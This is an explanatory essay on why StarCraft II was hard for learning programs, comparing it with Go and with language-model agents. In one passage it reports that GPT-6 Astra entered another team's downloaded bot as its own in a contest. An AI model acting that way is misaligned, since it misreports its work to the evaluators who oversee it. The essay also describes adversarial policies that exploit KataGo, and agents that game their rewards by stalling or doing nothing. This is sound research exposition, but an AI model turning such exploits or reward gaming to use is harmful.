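Vinyals and colleagues also looked for circles in the full 44-day league. At each stage, they computed the equilibrium mixture of all the players so far, which would include old versions if they were still useful against newer ones. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players. For example, one main agent entered it when created on day 20, but newer agents had made that agent useless by day 25. The main agents also got better against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of training, such as very early aircraft, and became harder for the main exploiters to beat.

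The league therefore improved steadily without cycling through the same strategies. But these tests used only opponents that DeepMind's own methods had produced, and people might have found weaknesses that the exploiters missed.

### A circle in Go

AlphaZero learned Go by playing only against the latest version of itself, without exploiters, and became stronger than any person. There is also less reason to expect circles in Go. Both players see everything, and if the rules forbid repeated positions, every game has to end. Such a game always has a best way to play that needs no randomness and has no counter. StarCraft II players have no such guarantee, because an opponent who can predict their plan may be able to prepare for it unseen.

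But no program plays Go perfectly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Like AlphaStar's main exploiters, these attackers practiced against one particular opponent. They played frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones as they improved. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

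Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move. At that setting, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It did better with more search, but even at ten million simulations a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 percent of 50 games.

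The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the attacker is bad at ordinary Go and loses to amateurs.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo played ordinary Go against a newer KataGo in 2026 and won only 2–1, even with a two-stone head start.

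### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even with very little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move.

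*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of fixing the weakness by training new attackers against each repaired program. The table shows the results at 65,536 simulations a move.

| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training from positions with ring attacks (KataGo's version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defending against them | 42% |
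| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

The nine rounds of attack and defense resemble AlphaStar's league. KataGo learned to win almost every game against each attacker it had trained on, but new attackers used rings of slightly different shapes and sizes, which look like the same trick to a person. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defended program, won 81 percent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations a move, but only 4 percent when it ran 4,096.

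This doesn't show that a league would fail in Go. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so KataGo trained against only nine attackers this way, far fewer than a large league could provide. Both groups of researchers suggest that training against many different opponents might help.

The transformer test checked whether the problem came from the usual Go network, which builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighborhoods and might misjudge large rings. The transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits certain mistakes.

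Since these tests, the KataGo project has released stronger networks, in March and April 2026. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo's newer transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These announcements don't mention the ring attack, so it isn't clear whether it still works. KataGo's ratings don't show this either. The project rates each network against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but they are all KataGo networks and may share the weakness.

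The circle in Go differs from those in StarCraft II because beginners can learn to defend a ring of stones without getting worse at anything else. In StarCraft II, a player who builds soldiers to stop an early attack has less money for a second base. Preparing for one plan makes a player weaker against another, and more knowledge can't remove that trade-off.

### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests picturing a game as a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up. The width at each height shows how many strategies of about that strength beat each other in circles. Few strategies lose to everything and few beat nearly everything, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

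"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain enormous circles of strategies. In its construction, each strategy uses its early moves as a code to tell the opponent which strategy it is. Both players then follow a preset table of who should win, so any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including one circle containing all of these strategies. Go players can send about 1,000 bits this way, which allows a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

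Czarnecki and colleagues give 36,000 bits for a ten-minute game of StarCraft, assuming 60 actions a second. At StarCraft II's 22.4 steps a second, the same argument gives about 13,000 bits, still far more than in Go. This doesn't show that StarCraft II is more circular than Go for real players, because the figure depends mainly on the game's length and nobody who wants to win would play these strategies.

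The researchers also tested their idea with about 1,000 programs for each of several small games. They computed the equilibrium mixture of all the programs, set aside the programs in that mixture as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. A large layer means many strategies are needed to answer each other. As expected, the layers were largest at middling strength and shrank toward the strongest and weakest programs.

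This tells us little about the full games. Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go only on boards of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 points. For StarCraft II, they used 900 players from AlphaStar's league, and they warn that the result reflects AlphaStar's training more than the game. For example, the earliest players look extremely weak partly because all the later ones had trained to beat them.

Wang and colleagues also see their results as evidence against the idea that circles mostly disappear among strong players, since KataGo is far stronger than any human player and is still part of one. The spinning-top study could easily have missed such a circle because it sampled general-purpose search programs, not programs trained to beat one opponent.

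In a simulation from the study, each new program had to beat a group of earlier ones on average. Training went in endless circles when the groups were small, but nearly always reached the best strategy when they were above a certain size. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that programs need fewer opponents if something else, such as search or imitating people, already makes them play well. This may partly explain why self-play was enough for AlphaZero, which could search, while AlphaStar needed a league.

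Like AlphaStar, the best Generals.io agent had to cope with hidden information and used no search, but it got stronger after its developers stopped training it against a pool of varied opponents. AlphaStar's need for a league may therefore be only partly due to StarCraft II's rules.

### Whether circles make StarCraft II strategically deep

A game can be completely circular and still have a very simple strategy. Rock-paper-scissors players can't do better than choosing at random unless their opponent is predictable. In the three-opening game, a player who always plays safe loses at most about 144 rating points, a small part of the gap between beginners and champions.

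In AlphaStar's league, newer agents usually beat older ones whatever strategies the older ones used, so general improvement mattered more than finding the right counter. If the game had been mostly about strategies that beat each other in a circle, old strategies would have kept coming back.

Because some strategies in StarCraft II beat each other in a circle, the best players can't rely on carrying out one good plan well. They have to know several plans, vary them and recognize what the opponent is doing. But a person can remember a short list of plans and counters, so this adds only modestly to the game's strategic depth. It adds more to the difficulty for a learning program, which can forget how to counter a plan as soon as its opponents stop using it.

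## Why a simple strategy can still be hard to learn

If choosing a good plan in StarCraft II takes less knowledge and calculation than it does in Go, it seems odd that programs found the game harder to learn. The usual explanation is that a learning program doesn't start with any plans to choose from. The argument goes like this:

1. Choosing among ready-made plans is a small problem.
2. A program like AlphaStar doesn't get plans. It gets commands for units and buildings, and a result at the end of the game.
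3. A plan wins games only if the player carries it out well, so a good plan looks bad when a program first tries it clumsily.
4. A program that learns by trial and error therefore drops the plan before it has learned to use it.

If this is right, the path from random play to a good plan matters most, and even a plan that can be stated in one sentence can be very hard for a program to learn.

Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to build ground soldiers and fight with them. If it builds aircraft instead and uses them naively, it will win less often. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to put up the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them well, which takes a precise series of commands over thousands of steps. It is very unlikely to do all this by chance. A coach could tell a human player to build aircraft when the enemy has nothing that can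 shoot them down.

### Exploration and credit assignment

The example involves two standard problems in reinforcement learning. One is exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best yet. A program that always did what had worked best so far would never build an aircraft.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions contributed to a result. Suppose a program loses a battle in the tenth minute because it didn't build a second base in the third minute. The loss comes more than 1,000 decisions after the mistake, and hundreds of those decisions were harmless or good. In a similar example from Plaat, a player decides early which units to build and sees the consequences only when the armies meet.

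Wins and losses alone are a very noisy guide to which decisions were good. Suppose that training one extra worker at the right moment raises the chance of winning from 50 to 50.5 percent. A program using only wins and losses would need about 80,000 games with the extra worker and 80,000 without it to be fairly sure that the difference wasn't luck. A value function helps because it can estimate how good the position is soon after the decision, but it has to be trained on the results of earlier games.

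Credit assignment was much easier for AlphaGo Zero, because its search produced a separate training target for each of the 200 or so moves in a game.

### The chance of finding a plan by accident

Suppose a plan consists of 20 commands in a fixed order, and a program that hasn't learned the plan gives the right command 5 percent of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take about three billion years on average.

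This calculation is too pessimistic, because the commands don't have to follow each other directly. Once a building is up, it usually stays up, and the program can do other things before it takes the next step. AlphaStar makes about 1,600 decisions in ten minutes. If each decision has the same chance of completing the next step, and completed steps stay completed, the chance of finishing all 20 within ten minutes is:

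| Chance of taking the next step at each decision | Chance of completing the plan in one game |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost certain, after 400 decisions on average |
| 1% | About 1 in 5 |
| 0.2% | About 1 in 4 billion |

The last row shows roughly what a program would get by choosing at random among 500 types of action, even if it always picked suitable units and targets. If it were 25 times more likely to take the next step, it would go from never finding the plan to finding it in nearly every game. Imitating people and shortening the list of commands can both raise these chances.

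The table is still too optimistic in other ways. It leaves out the opponent, who may win before the program finishes, and it counts a step as completed even if the program took it too late to be useful.

### How a program gives up on a good plan

A program that finds a good plan has to keep using it while it still plays the plan badly. Suppose a program wins half its games with ground soldiers. With aircraft it wins only 20 percent at first, but it would win 60 percent after 5,000 games of practice with them. It starts by using aircraft in 10 percent of its games. Because aircraft usually lose, training cuts this share by a tenth after every 1,000 games, so the program never gets the practice it needs.

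The program plays 100 games with aircraft in its first 1,000, then 90 in the next 1,000, then 81, and so on. The total number of aircraft games stays below 1,000 however long it trains, so it never gets the 5,000 it needs, and it ends up using ground soldiers in almost every game.

If the program had to use aircraft in 10 percent of its games, it would get enough practice with them within 50,000 games. Until then, the rule would lower its overall win rate by at most three percentage points.

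AlphaStar's extra rewards for following strategies from human games worked a bit like such a rule. Vinyals and colleagues compared the agent's build order with the one in the human game by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Each type of extra reward was active a quarter of the time, so the agents also practised playing only to win. The rewards kept strategies in use that the agents might otherwise have dropped after a few losses.

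### Learning from scratch in 2017

When DeepMind and Blizzard opened StarCraft II to researchers in 2017, Vinyals and colleagues tested how far standard reinforcement learning could get in the full game. They trained three neural network designs 100 times each, with different training settings. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, or nearly seven years of play. The networks played against the game's easiest built-in computer opponent, and a game that lasted 30 minutes counted as a draw.

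None of the agents learned to win a single game. When the reward was the result of the game, the most successful agent learned to avoid losing. It played Terran, whose buildings can lift off and fly, and it moved them out of the enemy's reach until time ran out.

The researchers also tried a more frequent reward, the score that Blizzard shows players after a game. It rises as a player collects resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Most agents trained this way left their starting workers mining and built nothing else. This makes sense because a program begins with random commands, most of which disturb the workers and lower the score. Doing nothing scores better than almost anything the program tries, although building more workers would soon bring in far more resources.

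The team also made seven small practice games, each with its own scoring. The table shows average scores in four of them, using the best result among the three network designs.

| Practice game | Random commands | Best learning agent | DeepMind game tester (novice) | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a soldier to a marked spot | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Defeat groups of enemy Roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
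| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines, a basic Terran soldier | Under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents did well when a good action was rewarded almost immediately. They did worst at building Marines, which requires a player to first train workers, collect minerals, and put up supply buildings and barracks. Even though the practice game removed every command that wasn't needed, the best agent built only six Marines on average, while a method that tried many random networks and kept the best one built eight.

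People found this task easy. The novice tester did slightly better than the Grandmaster, so there can't be much strategy to master. This is probably the clearest case of a simple plan that a program failed to learn.

However, the agents had weaknesses that later programs didn't share. They chose the parts of each action independently, which can produce nonsensical orders, and two of the three designs had no memory. Better methods might have learned to build Marines without human help.

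### AlphaStar with and without human games

In 2019, DeepMind tested a much better program, AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions that differed only in how they used human games. They used their usual small setup, with ten billion training steps. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and a very easy built-in opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
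|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games was only a little better than a program that does nothing, although it used the same kind of network and learning method as the best agent.

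This agent started with everything the imitating network had learned, but reinforcement learning raised the score by only 84 points, from 936 to 1,020. With the penalty and the extra rewards, the gain was 604 points. So a good starting point was not enough, and the agent also needed something to keep it from losing what it had learned from people. This fits the idea that trial and error makes a program drop plans too early, but the penalty may also have helped more generally by preventing sudden, harmful changes to the network during training.

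AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and after about a billion moves of self-play it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. A version of AlphaStar trained without human games took ten times as many steps and still couldn't reliably beat a very easy opponent. However, AlphaGo Zero did much more computing for each move because it searched ahead.

Go is also easier to learn from random play because every game has a winner. Once the board fills up, the players count their points, and the half point added to White's score prevents a tie. In StarCraft II, two players who give random commands would rarely destroy all of each other's buildings, so most of their games would have no winner to learn from.

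A good plan carried out badly can also lose in Go. For example, a player who invades a corner without knowing the follow-up moves will probably lose the stones. AlphaGo Zero's search helped because it explored the follow-up moves before evaluating the invasion.

DeepMind's experiment leaves open whether more training would have been enough. It ran for ten billion steps, a small fraction of what the full AlphaStar used. The best Generals.io agent, which also learned without human games, trained for 260 billion steps. However, getting from random play to sensible play is much easier in Generals.io, because the game has very few kinds of command and a player who moves armies at random will capture some territory.

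### Giving programs ready-made commands

If StarCraft II is hard mainly because a program must build plans out of unit commands, it should become much easier with macro-actions, ready-made commands that each stand for many small ones. Two Chinese teams tried macro-actions in 2018.

In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) took their macro-actions from recorded expert games. They looked for sequences of commands that often occurred together, such as selecting a worker, ordering it to build something and sending it back to the minerals, and removed repetitive or pointless ones. Every eight seconds, a controller in their program chose whether to deal with the base or the army, and a second network for that area then chose a macro-action every second.

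The other program, TStarBot1, used 165 macro-actions written by hand by Sun and colleagues at Tencent. Thirteen put up buildings, 22 produced units, 27 bought upgrades, three managed resources and the other 100 were for fighting. For the fighting commands, the team divided the map into nine zones, added a tenth for the whole map, and wrote a command for sending the soldiers in any zone to any other. The program was told which commands were available at each moment and received a reward only for the result of the game.

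| | Pang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Protoss against Terran on a small map, with two types of soldier and no second base | Zerg against Zerg on a full-size map |
| Hardware | 4 graphics processors and 48 processor threads | 1 graphics processor and 3,840 processors |
| Training time | Days | One to two days |
| Result | Won 93% of games against level 7 | Beat all ten levels |

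StarCraft II's built-in opponent has numbered difficulty levels, and level 7 is the strongest that doesn't cheat. The best version of Pang and colleagues' program won all 100 test games against level 1, which none of the 2017 agents had beaten. It won 74 percent of its games against level 8 and 43 percent against level 10, although it had never trained against either.

TStarBot1 played on the same map as the 2017 agents and learned from the same kind of reward, based on whether it won, drew or lost. It used far more processors to run the game, but Pang and colleagues succeeded with a single machine, so extra computing can't fully explain TStarBot1's success.

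One version of Pang and colleagues' program made almost no decisions about fighting. Its only attack command sent the whole army to a fixed series of places where enemies were likely to have bases. It still won 78 percent of its games against level 7 and 60 percent against level 10, where it did better than the otherwise better version. Using ready-made commands, it learned by trial and error to build workers until it had nearly enough, then build soldiers, then attack. That plan is as simple as the ones coaches give beginners.

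Even with the ready-made commands, a program that loses almost every game has little to learn from. When the program trained against level 7 from the beginning, it hardly improved, so the team started it against level 2 and moved up through level 5. Against strong opponents it also learned poorly from wins and losses alone, so the team had to add rewards for things like the number of workers and soldiers.

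These results suggest that choosing among ready-made plans is a small problem, but only at a modest level of play. Vinyals and colleagues warned in 2017 that the built-in opponents follow fixed rules and use narrow, easily exploited strategies. Sun and colleagues cite an informal estimate that level 10 plays like a human in the Platinum or Diamond league, which would put it between the middle and the top 30 percent of players. Choosing plans against a professional could be much harder.

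### Language models that choose commands

Another test of the argument is to use a program that starts with the plans. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about StarCraft and can describe a sensible build order.

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) presents EpicStar, a program in which a language model plays Protoss by choosing among 72 ready-made commands, such as training a certain unit, sending a scout or attacking. EpicStar also has a memory of 4,592 moments from five games won by a program that follows hand-written rules. At each point it looks up the three most similar moments and can either copy what that program did or come up with something new.

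With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar won 75 percent of its games against level 5 of the game's built-in opponent, compared with 60 percent for an earlier method. Its best win rate against level 6 was 30 percent, with GPT-4o mini. Wu and Hu put level 6 at about the top of the Silver league, the second lowest of seven leagues.

The EpicStar paper attributes the difficulty to strategic drift, meaning that the model makes decisions that seem reasonable in the moment but don't add up to a consistent plan. EpicStar has the model describe the strategy behind the remembered moments and keeps that description in its instructions. The program won 12 of 40 games against level 6 with this step and five without it. The difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that knowing a plan and sticking to it are separate skills.

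The models were old by the time the paper came out in August 2026, and Wu and Hu had first presented the work at a workshop in 2025. GPT-6 did much better in *JEV-Star*, where it set goals and a faster model, JEV, chose the commands. Together they beat level 7 twice. Older language models' trouble with sticking to a plan is therefore weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

JEV's games without GPT-6 show how a program can fail even with good commands. In its only full game alone, against level 2, JEV never built a second base. A command appeared on its list only when the player could afford it, and JEV kept spending its minerals on cheaper things. To save for a base, it would have had to turn down purchases that looked useful while the base was not yet on the list. JEV also bought better weapons and armor for aircraft but never ordered a combat aircraft. When GPT-6 set the goals, the system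 reserved minerals for a second base and ordered it within three minutes in all four games it won.

The same models did badly in 105 small battles where each unit needed its own orders. JEV won three alone and seven with a plan from GPT-6. With the plan, it destroyed 38 percent of enemy units on average instead of 17, but rarely enough to win. The battles differ from full games in many ways, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-6 could beat the strongest fair opponent when ordinary code handled the details of fighting, while its plans rarely led to a win when JEV had to handle them.

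### Language models that write programs

A language model that writes a program to play StarCraft has to turn its plans into working instructions for every unit. In the StarSkirmish tests, models had one hour to write such a program for StarCraft: Brood War. They started with the code of three simple demonstration programs, a program that only mined, and tools for simulating battles and analyzing maps, but had no internet access.

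In October 2026, McPheeters tested nine models. Each wrote five programs, and each program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its programs won only about 19 of 270 games (7 percent) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the three strongest programs written by people.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents. GPT-6 Astra started playing them early in the hour, while it was still losing, which is the opposite of giving up on a plan because it loses at first. Some weaker models rarely or never played strong opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception to the link between strong opponents and high scores. It scored almost as well as the third-placed model while practising mostly against weak opponents.

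The 7 percent figure shows that knowing common plans isn't enough to play well, but some of the gap comes from the time limit. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, noted in September that the best models now benefit a lot from working for longer than an hour. In a separate live contest, GPT-6 Astra was struggling to keep up when it downloaded the code of Stardust and entered it as its own, according to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and said a few hours later that the repaired program could beat top opponents. That remark is much weaker evidence than 270 test games, but it suggests that models can do better than 7 percent.

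Language models have done much better against StarCraft II's built-in opponents. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had models write complete programs using only the game's basic commands, with no library of ready-made commands and no stated time limit. They tested each program in 16 games on maps it hadn't seen. The table shows the results at levels 7 and 10.

| Model | Wins out of 16 at level 7 | Wins out of 16 at level 10 |
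|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 to 10 on average | 0 in every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12, 16 and 16 in three attempts | 16, 5 and 12 in three attempts |

GPT-6 Astra's level 7 programs were winning about 14 of 16 games within an hour, whereas the 2017 agents had not beaten level 1 after the equivalent of nearly seven years of practice.

One working session shows why the models learn so much faster. A model's program won a practice game but took almost all the time allowed. The model reran the game while recording the army's actions, and found that the program did not store the locations of enemy buildings and that the army was wandering around despite its orders to attack. The model added a systematic search of the map by several squads, and the program then won the same game in a third of the time.

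The slow win would have made a program that learned only from results more likely to play that way again. The model had enough information about the game to infer a likely reason the win had taken so long. Getting from basic commands to a working plan is therefore very hard by trial and error, but much easier for a learner that can find the causes of its mistakes.

These programs have been tested only against built-in opponents, and some are too closely fitted to the opponent they were written for. The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote for level 7 won at most one game in six against level 10. These results don't show that a model could write a program that beats strong human players.

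### Whether the commands contain the strategy

The ready-made commands in the 2018 experiments may include much of the strategy. If so, people had already made part of the choice for the programs, and the experiments are less convincing evidence that choosing a plan is easy.

Sun and colleagues gave their first program commands that told units to gather before attacking, shoot at the closest enemy and run away when badly hurt. The commands also handled which worker would build something and where. The team's second program, TStarBot2, had more detailed commands and hand-written rules for choosing among them. It also beat all ten levels of the game's built-in AI, without any training, using only the knowledge that people had put into its commands and rules.

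Pang and colleagues built their program's list of commands from the most common ones in experts' games, so the list reflects what good players tend to do. They also decided in advance that the program would use two types of soldier and stay on one base. By leaving out bad options, they made some of the strategic decisions themselves.

But the commands can't contain the whole strategy, because JEV had a similar set when it played alone and still failed to beat a weak opponent. It spent its resources without any goal. Since a better controller won with such commands, there was still something to learn. This comparison isn't perfect either, because *JEV-Star* improved the descriptions of the commands at the same time as it added GPT-6.

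The commands mostly contain knowledge about how to carry out a plan, and some about which plans are worth trying. The experiments show that the two kinds of knowledge together make the game much easier to learn, but they can't show exactly how much each contributes.

### What people know before they start

People also use instructions and everyday knowledge to learn StarCraft II. Sun and colleagues point out that a beginner can read in a tutorial that a worker builds a Roach Warren, that this building makes it possible to produce Roaches, and that each Roach costs 75 minerals and 25 gas. The game has thousands of rules like these, and a program that learns by trial and error has to discover them from wins and losses. Even before they start, people know that soldiers fight, that buying things uses up money and that seeing the enemy coming helps.

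It is therefore unfair to expect a program with none of people's knowledge to understand a simple strategy as quickly as they do. A person who had never seen a computer game and had no instructions might also need a very long time to build a first Marine.

This objection doesn't refute the argument, because it also means that the strategy is simple only for someone who already has the right knowledge. The question is then why missing human knowledge hurt programs so much more in StarCraft II than in Go. DeepMind's experiments avoid the unfair comparison with people by comparing programs with other programs in each game. Programs trained without human games did better in Go but far worse in StarCraft II.

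An important flaw in the comparison is that AlphaGo Zero could search and AlphaStar couldn't. Some of what AlphaStar learned from human games may have substituted for search. A StarCraft II program that could look ahead with little computation might discover simple plans, such as building aircraft or a second base, without examples from human games.
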